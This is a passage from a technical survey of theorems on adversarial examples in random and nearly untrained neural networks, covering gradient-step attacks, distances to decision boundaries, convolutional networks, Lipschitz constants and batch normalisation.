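$D_j(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron in layer $j$ and a 0 for each inactive neuron, so the bracket is nonzero only for neurons that switch. $B_j(y)$ is the product of the matrices from the input up to layer $j$, and $A_j(x)$ is the product from layer $j$ to the output.

The number of neurons that switch in layer $j$ depends on how far the signal there can move relative to its length, which is determined by the narrowest layer before layer $j$. Suppose that an input with $d = 3{,}072$ and length 55.4 goes through a layer of 100 neurons and then one of 3,072, ignoring the ReLU. The signal has length 10 in the narrow layer and 55.4 again in the wide one. A displacement of length 1 in a random direction shrinks and grows with the signal, so it stays at 1.8% of the signal's length. But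 an attacker can choose a direction that the first matrix does not shrink, so that the displacement has length up to 1.18 in the narrow layer, about 12% of the signal's length. The next matrix stretches both by about the same factor, so the displacement remains at about 12% in the wide layer. In general, a displacement of length 1 can grow to about $1/\sqrt{b}$ of the signal's length, where $b$ is the width of the narrowest layer so far, and a later wide layer cannot reduce this fraction.

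The same narrow layer also makes the proof easier. Once the signal has passed through 100 neurons, their 100 outputs determine everything that happens to it later, so the grid of test points, which has to cover all displacements at once, needs a number of points exponential in 100 rather than 3,072. Bartlett and colleagues therefore build a new grid at each layer that is narrower than all earlier ones. If layer $j$ is not much wider than the narrowest layer before it, they count switching neurons, as Daniely and Schacham did for narrow networks. If layer $j$ is much wider, they adapt the grid argument that Bubeck and colleagues used for wide two-layer networks.

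The exponent $c_2$ is large. In the published proof, the smallest width must exceed a constant times $\log m_{\max}$ raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer and a constant of 1, layers a few thousand neurons wide would miss this bound by more than 200 orders of magnitude. The theorem shows which quantities matter as networks grow, but its guarantee doesn't apply to any network that could be built.

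### Very deep ReLU networks can be almost constant

The constants also grow with depth, and some limit on depth is unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues consider ReLU networks with at least $d^3$ hidden layers, all of the same width, which must be at least a certain power of the depth and $d$ but not too large. With probability at least 0.9, all inputs $x$ and $y$ of length 1 satisfy

$$\frac{|f(x) - f(y)|}{|f(x)|} \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d}}.$$

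When the right-hand side is below 1, the output has the same sign at every input of length 1. Rescaling the input of a ReLU network only rescales its output, so the sign is the same at every nonzero input. Only a perturbation that moves the input to zero can change the sign.

This happens because each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between any two signals. If two inputs form an angle $\theta$, the cosine of the angle between them after one very wide layer is

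$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cos\theta.$$

Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two, 53 after three and only 5 after 100. From there, the angle shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the depth. Two opposite inputs become perpendicular after the first layer, because they activate disjoint sets of neurons. In a deep network, the output neuron therefore receives almost the same signal, up to scale, for every input.

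This effect is not visible from the gradient at a single input. The gradient's direction there is uniformly random at any depth, and a linear approximation would place the decision boundary at a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, but the very deep network has no boundary at that distance. Its output hardly varies even though the slope at $x$ is steep, so the gradient must change direction within a much shorter distance. Even in a random network, therefore, a large gradient relative to the output is not enough for an adversarial example.

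Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between constant depth and depth $d^3$. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu describe the example's depth as exponential, although $d^3$ layers suffice. They point out that the network is unusual because it is unbalanced, meaning that it gives nearly all inputs the same sign. If both signs occur on a sizeable share of a high-dimensional sphere, then by isoperimetry most points on the sphere lie close to the boundary between them, whatever the depth. But the output of a deep network can be so rough that a single gradient step would probably miss this nearby boundary.

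### Removing the limit on width

The theorems of Bubeck and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues exclude networks whose width is exponential in $d$, but Montanari and Wu show that such extremely wide networks are not more robust. Their theorem fixes the depth and lets all widths go to infinity with $d$, at any rates. The activation must be continuous and not constant, and its derivative must exist and be continuous almost everywhere and grow at most polynomially. This covers the ReLU, smooth activations, and functions with unbounded derivatives such as $t^2$. For an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, one gradient step flips the sign of the output with probability tending to one. The step's length relative to the input is $1/\sqrt{d}$ times a factor that must grow with $d$, but can do so arbitrarily slowly.

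Their method, Gaussian conditioning, keeps track of what the attack has revealed about the weights and treats everything else as fresh randomness. In a two-layer network of the form used before, but with standard Gaussian output weights $a_\ell$ in place of random signs, let $g_\ell = w_\ell \cdot x$ be the pre-activation of neuron $\ell$. If $f(x) > 0$, the attacker moves to $x' = x - s\nabla f(x)$ for some step size $s$.

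As in the proof by Bubeck and colleagues, the output at $x$ reveals only the component of each $w_\ell$ along $x$, and the remainders are still random. The gradient then reveals one more combination of these remainders, since it is a weighted sum of all the $w_\ell$. After conditioning on this as well, the new pre-activations turn out to be

$$g'_\ell = (1-\mu)\,g_\ell \;-\; \beta\, a_\ell\,\psi'(g_\ell) \;-\; \gamma\, u_\ell,$$

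where the $u_\ell$ are fresh independent standard Gaussians. The coefficient $\mu$ is of order $s/d$, $\beta$ is close to $s/\sqrt{m}$, and $\gamma$ is of order $s/\sqrt{d}$. The term with $\beta$ arises because the gradient contains a small multiple of neuron $\ell$'s own weight vector. The term with $\gamma$ comes from the accidental overlap between $w_\ell$ and the weight vectors of all other neurons.

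In a network much wider than $d$, the accidental term is larger than the $\beta$ term for a single neuron. But the $u_\ell$ have random signs, so their effects on the output nearly cancel. The effects of the $\beta$ term all have the same sign, because neuron $\ell$ contributes $-a_\ell^2\,\psi'(g_\ell)^2\, s/m$ to first order. Together, these contributions from the $m$ neurons lower the output by about $s\,\mathbb{E}[\psi'(X)^2]$ for a standard Gaussian $X$. For the ReLU, a step of length 2 therefore flips the output's sign in about 95% of random networks when $d$ and $m$ are both large, however wide the network is.

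The coefficients $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the same random weights as the sum over neurons, so the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply. Montanari and Wu use a version that holds uniformly over all values of the three coefficients in a small range. This removes the ceiling on the width, because the proof only has to control the network over the values of three coefficients, whereas the earlier proofs had to control it for every displacement in a $d$-dimensional ball.

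In a deeper network, the same calculation proceeds layer by layer. The attack uses each layer's weight matrix only twice, once to carry the signal forward and once to carry the gradient backward, so the matrix is still random in every other direction. As above, the new pre-activations in each layer are therefore the old ones slightly shrunk, plus a multiple of the gradient with respect to that layer, plus a little independent noise.

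The method shows that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, whereas the earlier proofs showed this for the whole neighbourhood of $x$. The general theorem also gives no rate at which the failure probability goes to zero. A second theorem gives a rate for two-layer networks whose activation has a bounded slope, but its bound contains terms proportional to $d^{-1/4}$ and $m^{-1/4}$. To make these terms ten times smaller, $d$ and $m$ must both grow by a factor of 10,000.

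### How close the boundary can be

All these theorems show that a perturbation of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough, but they don't establish whether a much smaller one would be too. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) shows that a much smaller one is not enough for infinitely wide networks with ReLU activations and random weights and biases. The networks can have any combination of fully connected and convolutional layers, skip connections (which add the output of an earlier layer to a later one) and pooling (which sums over groups of neighbouring pixels).

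As the layers of such a network become infinitely wide, its outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. The network is then a Gaussian process, a random function fully described by the covariance between its values at each pair of inputs. De Palma and colleagues show that the typical size of the output at $x$ is at least $C\|x\|$ for some constant $C$, and that the typical difference between the outputs at $x$ and $y$ is at most $MC\|x-y\|$. The factor $M$ is 1 without pooling. With pooling, it is the square root of the number of pixels in the input divided by the number in the last layer before the image is flattened into a single list of numbers.

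A boundary can pass within distance $r$ of $x$ only if the output changes by at least $|f(x)|$ somewhere in the ball of radius $r$. The proof bounds the largest change over such a ball with Dudley's theorem, a standard estimate for the maximum of a Gaussian process. It compares this with the small probability that the output at $x$ was already close to zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is that no boundary lies within a distance of about

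$$\frac{\delta\,\|x\|}{M\sqrt{d}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem of Montanari and Wu also covers the infinitely wide limit, so for fully connected ReLU networks the two results together determine the distance to the boundary up to those factors and the dependence on $\delta$.

The constants are again far from sharp, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. For $d = 3{,}072$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the explicit bound guarantees a Euclidean distance of only about 0.0007% of the input's length, whereas the expected scale is 1.8%. Their bound for a direction chosen in advance is much better. With the same $M$ and $\delta$, an input can move by 3% of its length in any such direction without meeting a boundary, whatever the value of $d$.

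In experiments with random networks, De Palma and colleagues found the predicted scaling from about $d = 100$ upwards. They also trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training hardly changed the adversarial distance for MNIST, but shortened it by a factor of about three for CIFAR-10.

### Convolution and shared weights

A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small patch of the image and uses the same weights for every patch. Each position in the image has several numbers, called channels. A colour image has three channels, and later layers often have dozens or hundreds. With $N$ positions and $q$ channels, the input dimension is $d = Nq$.

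Sharing weights makes the proofs harder because the earlier arguments rely on each row of a layer's matrix being independently random, and they use this randomness to cover grids with exponentially many points. On an image with 224 by 224 positions, a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels acts as a matrix with 3.2 million rows and as many columns, but if it uses 3 by 3 patches, it has only 36,864 independent weights.

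*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) avoids grids by rotating the input. It treats the $q$ channel values at each position as a vector and applies the same rotation at every position. If the first layer has Gaussian weights, rotating the input has the same effect as rotating those weights, which does not change their distribution. A random network at the fixed input $x$ therefore behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated copy of $x$.

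Suppose that all activations are odd, meaning that $\psi(-t) = -\psi(t)$, as for the hyperbolic tangent. Then $f(-x) = -f(x)$. If $q$ is even, reversing the sign of every channel is itself a rotation, so the output is at least zero for at least half of all rotations and at most zero for at least half. The isoperimetric inequality for rotations says that when a set contains half of them, nearly all others lie within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{q}$ of it. Most rotated copies of $x$ therefore have a near neighbour where the output is zero or has the opposite sign. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, there is such a point within a distance of

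$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{q-2}}\,\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}},$$

where $\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the operator norm of the $q \times N$ matrix of channel values.

Only the first layer needs to be random. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as their activations are odd and their weights are independent of the first layer. This is consistent with the example of the nearly constant deep network, because a network with odd activations always gives $x$ and $-x$ opposite signs and so cannot be unbalanced. For the ReLU, Daniely has to prove that both signs occur often enough, so his theorem requires a fixed depth, random weights in every layer, and channel vectors of equal length at all positions. The number of channels must be much larger than $\log d$ but has no upper limit.

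The distance in these theorems depends mainly on the number of channels and much less on the size of the image. The ratio $\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}/\|x\|$ lies between $1/\sqrt{\min(q,N)}$ and 1. For a typical input with fewer positions than channels, the bound matches the $1/\sqrt{d}$ scale, but images have far more positions than channels. The theorem for odd activations needs at least 12 channels, even in the best case, to guarantee with 95% probability a perturbation shorter than the image itself. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for a three-channel colour image unless the first layer uses non-overlapping patches, where all pixel values in a patch can count as channels. The proof also does not show how to find the perturbation.

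### A Fourier argument for one gradient step

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) recover both the smaller distance and the gradient step in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. For a fixed image with pixel values between $-1$ and $1$, they prove that one gradient step of bounded length flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. If most pixel values are not close to zero, the image's length is of order $\sqrt{d}$, so the relative perturbation is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

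The proof follows the value–gradient–stability argument. Showing that the gradient is stable requires a bound on a convolutional layer's largest singular value, which measures how much the layer can stretch a signal. The bound comes from splitting the image into waves of different frequencies. A convolution turns each wave into another of the same frequency, changing only its strength and phase in each channel. The layer's large matrix therefore splits into separate blocks, one for each frequency, with at most $2q$ columns each. In the example above, a matrix with 3.2 million columns splits into blocks with at most 128 columns each.

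Each block is small enough for standard random matrix theory to apply. The probability that a block's singular values leave a fixed range is at most $0.01/N$, and there are at most $N$ blocks, so with probability at least 0.99 the singular values of every block stay in that range. The bound for a single block requires the numbers of channels to be at least a constant times $\log N$.

When the stretching is bounded, a step of bounded length can change the neurons' slopes only by a bounded total amount. The gradient is spread over very many coordinates, and its largest entry goes to zero as the image grows, so the effect of the changed slopes on the gradient also goes to zero.

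These conditions are stricter than those for fully connected networks. The depth must be constant, and the number of channels must shrink by at least a constant factor from each layer to the next, which brings back a milder form of Daniely and Schacham's original condition. Ordinary image networks instead start with three channels and have many more in later layers. Daniely and Mehalel remark that their main theorem uses only the upper bound on the singular values. For a random matrix, that bound doesn't require the number of channels to shrink, so a weaker condition may be enough.

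The activation must be twice differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. It must also satisfy $\psi(0) = 0$, and its slopes at $t$ and $-t$ must not both be close to zero for any $t$. The smooth function $\log(1+e^t) - \log 2$, which resembles the ReLU, meets these conditions. Daniely and Mehalel also list smoothed ReLUs that are zero for all negative inputs, but these have slope zero at $t = 0$ and so violate the slope condition as stated. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for the ReLU itself.

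The table lists the conditions of each theorem. It gives perturbation lengths relative to the length of the input and omits constants that depend on the depth or the failure probability.

| Theorem | Layers and activation | Widths or channels | Depth | Relative perturbation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before, all much wider than log d | Fixed | At most 1/√d, up to logarithms | Gradient flow |
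| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | Fixed | At most order 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, slope bounded by a power | All widths grow, at any rates | Fixed | 1/√d times a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly | One gradient step |
| De Palma and colleagues | Fully connected or convolutional, ReLU | Infinite | Fixed | At least order 1/√d without pooling, up to logarithms | None (lower bound on the distance) |
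| Daniely, odd activations | Random convolutional first layer, any later layers | Even number of input channels q | Any | At most order 1/√q, smaller for typical inputs | None (existence only) |
| Daniely, ReLU | Convolutional, ReLU | Channels much more numerous than log d | Fixed | As for odd activations, up to logarithms | None (existence only) |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, twice differentiable | Channels shrink by a constant factor, number between order log N and N | Fixed | At most order 1/√d | One gradient step |

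## The most sensitive input, and other ways to measure a perturbation

The theorems on random networks so far fix one input and measure the perturbation by its Euclidean length. An attacker who wants the change to an image to go unnoticed may instead have to limit the change to each pixel. A guarantee for every input depends on the largest gradient over all inputs, which can exceed the gradient at a typical input.

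### Limits on each pixel and dual norms

Suppose the output is nearly linear around $x$, with gradient $g$, and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. The best strategy is the fast gradient sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the output. The output then rises by about $\varepsilon(|g_1| + \dots + |g_d|)$. If the limit is instead a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon$, the best step points along $g$ and raises the output by about $\varepsilon\|g\|$.

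One rule covers both cases. For $p \ge 1$, the $\ell^p$ norm of a vector is $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is its largest absolute entry. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

and $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The Euclidean norm ($p=2$) is its own dual. A limit on every coordinate ($p=\infty$) pairs with the sum of the absolute gradient entries ($q=1$). A limit on the summed changes ($p=1$) pairs with the largest gradient entry ($q=\infty$), because the attacker does best to spend the whole allowance on the most sensitive coordinate.

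Take $d = 3{,}072$ and a gradient of Euclidean length 1 whose entries all have size $1/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.018$. A step of Euclidean length 0.01 raises the output by at most 0.01. Changing every coordinate by 0.01 can raise it by about 0.55, which is $\sqrt{d} \approx 55$ times as much. But the second perturbation is also 55 times as long in Euclidean terms, so the larger increase comes from allowing a longer step. If the gradient had only one nonzero entry, both perturbations would raise the output by at most 0.01. For a gradient in a random direction, the factor is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$.

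*Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases with Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) compares norms fairly by setting the limit on the perturbation's size to $\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, which keeps the change per pixel the same. When the gradient entries are of similar size, the effect on the output is then about $\varepsilon_\infty d$ times a typical entry in any norm. A network therefore stays equally robust on larger images only if its gradient entries shrink like $1/d$. In a linear function with the usual random weights, they shrink only like $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the effect grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

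### Counting paths through an untrained network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this calculation to a large class of ReLU networks, including fully connected networks and convolutional networks with or without strides (a strided layer skips positions in the image). They assume that the weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, and that weights are independent across layers and uncorrelated within a layer. They also assume that each ReLU blocks its signal half of the time, independently of the weights, and that every pixel is connected to the output in the same way, which is true of convolutional networks except near the image borders.

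By the chain rule, the derivative of an output with respect to pixel $i$ is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise. The contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!2}\right] = \sum_{\text{paths from } i}\ \prod_{v \text{ on path}} \frac{2}{d_v}\cdot\frac12 = \sum_{\text{paths from } i}\ \prod_{v \text{ on path}} \frac{1}{d_v},$$

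where $d_v$ is the number of inputs to neuron $v$. The last product is a probability. Start at the output and walk backwards, choosing one of the incoming connections at random each time. The product is the chance of following that particular path. Since the walk must end at some pixel, the probabilities for all pixels add up to 1, and by symmetry each pixel gets $1/d$.

The mean squared length of the gradient is therefore 1 for every architecture in the class, a typical entry has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the sum of the absolute values of the entries is of order $\sqrt{d}$. Weight sharing does not change these results, because two connections that leave the same neuron never use the same filter weight.

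The assumption about the ReLUs is not strictly true, since the weights determine which neurons are active, but Bartlett and colleagues' symmetry argument justifies it for fully connected Gaussian networks. A more serious limitation is that the calculation concerns the gradient at a single point. A large sum of entries does not by itself establish that an adversarial example exists, because the calculation also applies to the very deep random networks whose output has the same sign almost everywhere.

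Average pooling replaces each group of $a$ neighbouring neurons with their mean. Its weights are fixed at $1/a$, so their squares are smaller than the usual variance, and each such layer shortens the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{a}$. If pooling reduces the image to one position per channel, the sum of the gradient entries should no longer grow with image size.

### Image size in trained networks

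The theorem covers only untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the growth persists after training. For the 2018 version, they assembled about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes at 256 by 256 pixels and shrank them to 128, 64 and 32 pixels per side. They trained ten convolutional networks at each of the four sizes, all with the same number of parameters. They then attacked the networks by changing each normalised pixel value by 0.006. From the smallest to the largest images, $\sqrt{d}$ grows by a factor of eight. The average sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient grew almost linearly with $\sqrt{d}$. Vulnerability to the attack did too, but it levelled off somewhat at the largest size.

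The paper puts the sum at about 100 for the largest images and the resulting first-order increase in the loss at about 2.7. But 0.006 times 100 is 0.6, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

Shrinking a photograph removes detail, which could itself affect robustness. The experiments in the 2019 ICML version therefore also used CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side, which adds pixels but no information. Vulnerability still grew with image size. Tanay and Griffin found the opposite when they enlarged handwritten digits for a linear classifier. Their classifier had aligned its weights with the data, whereas the deep networks apparently kept some of the sensitivity they had at random initialization.

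Measurements during training support this reading. After about 50 passes through the data, the average gradient sum on the training images fell steadily and stopped depending on image size, even without regularisation. On test images it rose and scaled like $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training points. A weakness of this comparison is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the probability assigned to wrong classes as a factor, so it shrinks on training images as the network becomes confident about them, even if the gradients of the class scores do not.

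The prediction about average pooling was only partly correct. The researchers trained 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10, and those with average pooling were more robust than those with strides or max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each group), but less robust than the theorem predicts. Their gradients grew about tenfold during training, which did not happen in the strided networks.

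In the experiments on enlarged images, the gradients at the test images were on average about half as large as those at nearby points. So even on real data, the gradient at the input can understate the slope an attacker can exploit nearby.

### The largest gradient over all inputs

For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length over all inputs where the gradient exists. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) estimates it for networks with $h$ hidden layers of width $m$. The hidden weights have variance $2/m$ and the output weights have variance 1. These variances make the output and the gradient $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than under the usual scaling but do not affect their ratio.

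With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant lies between two constant multiples of $\sqrt{d}$ with high probability, for any biases and almost any width. The gradient at a fixed input also has length of order $\sqrt{d}$, so the most sensitive input is only a constant factor more sensitive than a typical one.

This bound also limits how small a successful perturbation can be. Without biases, $|f(x)|$ is typically about $\|x\|$ at a fixed input $x$. Dividing it by the Lipschitz constant gives a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, and no shorter perturbation can flip the sign of the output. Bubeck and colleagues' attack flips it with a step of the same order. For shallow random ReLU networks, the two results therefore determine the distance to the decision boundary up to constants at finite width, whereas De Palma and colleagues' lower bound on that distance requires infinite width.

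The upper bound has to control the gradient at infinitely many inputs. Once we know which neurons are active, however, a ReLU network is a fixed linear function, so its gradient takes at most one value for each activation pattern. Most conceivable patterns never occur. Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along a plane, and $m$ planes can create only a limited number of regions. For $d = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$, there are $2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$ ways of switching 1,000 neurons on or off, but at most about $2\times10^{26}$ can occur. With $h$ hidden layers, the number of patterns is at most

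$$\left(\frac{em}{d+1}\right)^{h(d+1)}.$$

The largest of $M$ Gaussian values of size $s$ is at most about $s\sqrt{2\ln M}$. Substituting the number of patterns for $M$ gives a factor of $\sqrt{h\,d\,\ln(m/d)}$, up to constants. For a single hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues can avoid the logarithm of the width because patterns that differ in only a few neurons have nearly the same gradient, and the number of patterns that differ in a sizeable share of the neurons doesn't grow with $m$.

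In deeper networks, the scale $s$ causes a larger loss. The proof bounds it by the product of the hidden matrices' operator norms. A square random matrix of this kind keeps a typical signal's length after the ReLU, but it can stretch the worst signal by about 2.8, and the product allows for the worst case in every layer at once. The high-probability upper bound is

$$C\,(3\sqrt2)^h\,\sqrt{\ln\!\left(\frac{em}{d+1}\right)}\,\sqrt{d},$$

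compared with a lower bound of $\sqrt{d}/4$ for networks with symmetric biases and a width of at least a constant times $dh^2$. For eight hidden layers, the depth factor alone is about 105,000. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the width factor is only 1.5.

### Depth and the change at p = 2

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, remove almost all of this gap and treat every $\ell^p$ norm. Let $L_p$ be the largest ratio of output change to input change when $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the input change. For networks without biases whose width is at least a constant times $d\,h^6(1+\ln h)$, they show that, up to constant factors,

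$$L_p \approx \begin{cases} \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{1+\ln h} & \text{for } 1 \le p < 2,\\ d^{\,1-1/p}\,\sqrt{1+\ln h} & \text{for } p \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

The exponential dependence on depth has become the square root of a logarithm, which is 1.8 for eight hidden layers and 2.4 for 100. But the required width is very large, about 2.5 billion neurons per layer at $d = 3{,}072$ and $h = 8$, ignoring the unspecified constant.

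The table compares the gradient at a typical input with the Lipschitz constant, for one hidden layer and $d = 3{,}072$. The last column omits constant factors.

| Limit on the perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient at a typical input | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (p = 1) | √(2 ln d) ≈ 4 | √d ≈ 55 |
| Euclidean length (p = 2) | √d ≈ 55 | √d ≈ 55 |
| Largest change to a coordinate (p = ∞) | 0.8 d ≈ 2,450 | d ≈ 3,072 |

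The dual norm of the gradient at a single input has the right order in $d$ when $p \ge 2$ but not when $p < 2$, and the first row shows the most extreme case. At a typical input, the slope with respect to any one pixel behaves like a standard Gaussian variable, and the largest of 3,072 such slopes is about 4. But across all inputs there are exponentially many (in $d$) substantially different gradients, and the largest of $e^{cd}$ Gaussian values is about $\sqrt{2cd}$. So at some inputs, almost the entire slope lies along a single pixel. The slope along one pixel cannot be of a higher order than $\sqrt{d}$, because a change to one pixel is also a Euclidean perturbation of the same length.

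Depth adds a logarithm for a similar reason. Two nearby inputs activate slightly different neurons in each layer, and over many layers these differences make the gradients at the two inputs almost unrelated. By the angle formula for very wide layers, the gradients at two inputs $3\pi/h$ radians apart (5.4 degrees for $h = 100$ layers) have a correlation of only about 1/8. A deeper network therefore has more distinct gradients, roughly $h^d$ up to constants in the exponent, and the square root of the logarithm of this number is $\sqrt{d\ln h}$. To prove this growth, Dirksen and colleagues measure output differences along one fixed direction at many inputs and apply Sudakov's inequality, a lower bound on the maximum of a Gaussian process.

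With biases, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. The same lower bounds hold for any bias distribution. But for a fixed symmetric distribution with bounded density and tails that fall at least exponentially, the upper bound has $\sqrt{h} + \sqrt{\ln m}$ in place of $\sqrt{1+\ln h}$. For $h = 8$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the first expression is about 3.3 times the second, ignoring constants.

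### Normalisation layers

In a network with normalisation layers, the product of the weight matrices' operator norms is no longer an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Batch normalisation, the best-known type, takes a matrix with one row per input in the batch and one column per feature, and divides each column by its Euclidean length. (The standard version first subtracts the column's mean.) *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that when such a network has linear activations, its Lipschitz constant with respect to the whole batch can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and thus has operator norm 1. Without normalisation, the Lipschitz constant would be 1.

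For example, suppose two features have columns $c_1$ and $c_2$ of length 1, separated by a tiny angle $\alpha$. The weights rotate the features by 30 degrees, giving new columns $0.87c_1 + 0.5c_2$ and $0.87c_2 - 0.5c_1$. In the second column, the part that $c_1$ and $c_2$ share mostly cancels, leaving a length of about 0.37. Normalisation stretches this column back to length 1, which also magnifies the remaining difference, so the angle between the columns becomes $2\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is small enough, 20 such layers enlarge it about a million times. Exactly parallel columns stay parallel at every depth. Two almost identical batches, one with parallel columns and one without, therefore end up about a million times as far apart as they began.

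Soleymani and colleagues' proof works for any number of features. They compare a batch whose columns are linearly dependent with a nearby batch whose columns are independent, and choose the weights layer by layer to spread out the columns of the second batch. The columns of the first batch cannot spread out in the same way, because neither the weights nor the normalisation can make dependent columns independent. A linear classifier halfway between the two outputs then gives them different labels with a fixed margin, although the distance between the inputs is exponentially small in the depth. The construction also works with mean subtraction and with ReLUs, using a constant shift to keep the ReLUs' inputs positive.

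These weights and inputs are specially chosen. In a numerical test with two features, the constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but the ratio of output change to input change stayed almost constant for randomly chosen nearby pairs. The theorem therefore shows that the Lipschitz constant is large and that some adversarial examples exist, but it does not show that the network is vulnerable at typical inputs.

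To look for the effect in trained networks, Soleymani and colleagues treated each image as a matrix of pixels, which can be written as a weighted sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is the product of a row profile and a column profile, and a few patterns account for most of a typical image. They added noise of equal total size in different forms: independent values for every pixel, one value for each row or column, or changes only to the weights of existing patterns. They tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures) and a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, changing only the weights generally reduced accuracy, confidence and margins less than the other forms of noise did.

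This fits the theory only loosely. The matrix in the theorem contains a batch of inputs, but the matrix in the experiments is a single image, so linear dependence means something different in each. At test time, batch normalisation usually divides by values stored during training, which makes each normalisation layer a fixed rescaling. Noise added by row or column caused early failures even though it often left the measures of rank unchanged or lowered them.

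Comparing otherwise identical networks with and without batch normalisation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST gives more direct evidence that normalisation plays a role. The normalised networks often stayed accurate at very low noise but then lost accuracy abruptly, while the others typically lost it more gradually.

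## Networks whose weights stay close to their random start

Some of the theorems on random networks also hold for trained ones when training changes the weights only slightly, which theorists call the lazy regime. A wide network can learn in this regime because tiny changes to its many neurons, each in the direction that helps, add up to a sizeable change in the output.

Wang and colleagues extended the one-step attack on random two-layer ReLU networks to networks whose weights stay close to their random start. They use inputs of length 1 and hidden weight vectors of length about $\sqrt{d}$, which gives the same outputs as the earlier scaling. They define a network as being in the lazy regime if its output weights stay fixed and every hidden weight vector stays within $C_0/\sqrt{m}$ of its starting value, for some constant $C_0$. For $d = 784$, $m = 100{,}000$ and $C_0 = 10$, this distance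 is about 0.03, or 0.1% of the vector's length.

Moving one weight vector by $C_0/\sqrt{m}$ changes that neuron's contribution to the output by at most $C_0/m$, so all $m$ neurons together can change the output by up to $C_0$. The random network's output is about 1 in size, so a moderate $C_0$ allows changes large enough to correct its labels.

### How the random gradient survives training

At the random start, the gradient has a length of about $0.71\sqrt{d}$. Training can change it in two ways. First, the weight vectors of the active neurons move, which changes the gradient by at most $C_0$, however large $d$ is. Second, some neurons switch on or off at $x$. Only a neuron whose pre-activation started within $C_0/\sqrt{m}$ of zero can do so, and with probability at least $1-\gamma$ there are at most

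$$C_0\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\log(1/\gamma)}$$

such neurons. In the example above, with $\gamma = 0.01$, that is about 3,600 of the 100,000. Their weight vectors still point in random directions perpendicular to $x$, so they largely cancel, and their total effect on the gradient is only about $\sqrt{d}$ times $m^{-1/4}$, up to constants.

The trained network therefore keeps nearly all of its random gradient. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient's length is at least $\sqrt{d}/4$, while the output is at most $2\sqrt{\log(2/\gamma)} + C_0$. They show that the gradient stays stable along the attacker's step by reusing the grid argument for random networks and counting the neurons that can switch when the weights and the input move at the same time.

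The resulting theorem fixes an input $x$ and requires

$$\max\{d^{2.4},\ C_3\log(1/\gamma)\} \le m \le C_4\exp(d^{0.24}).$$

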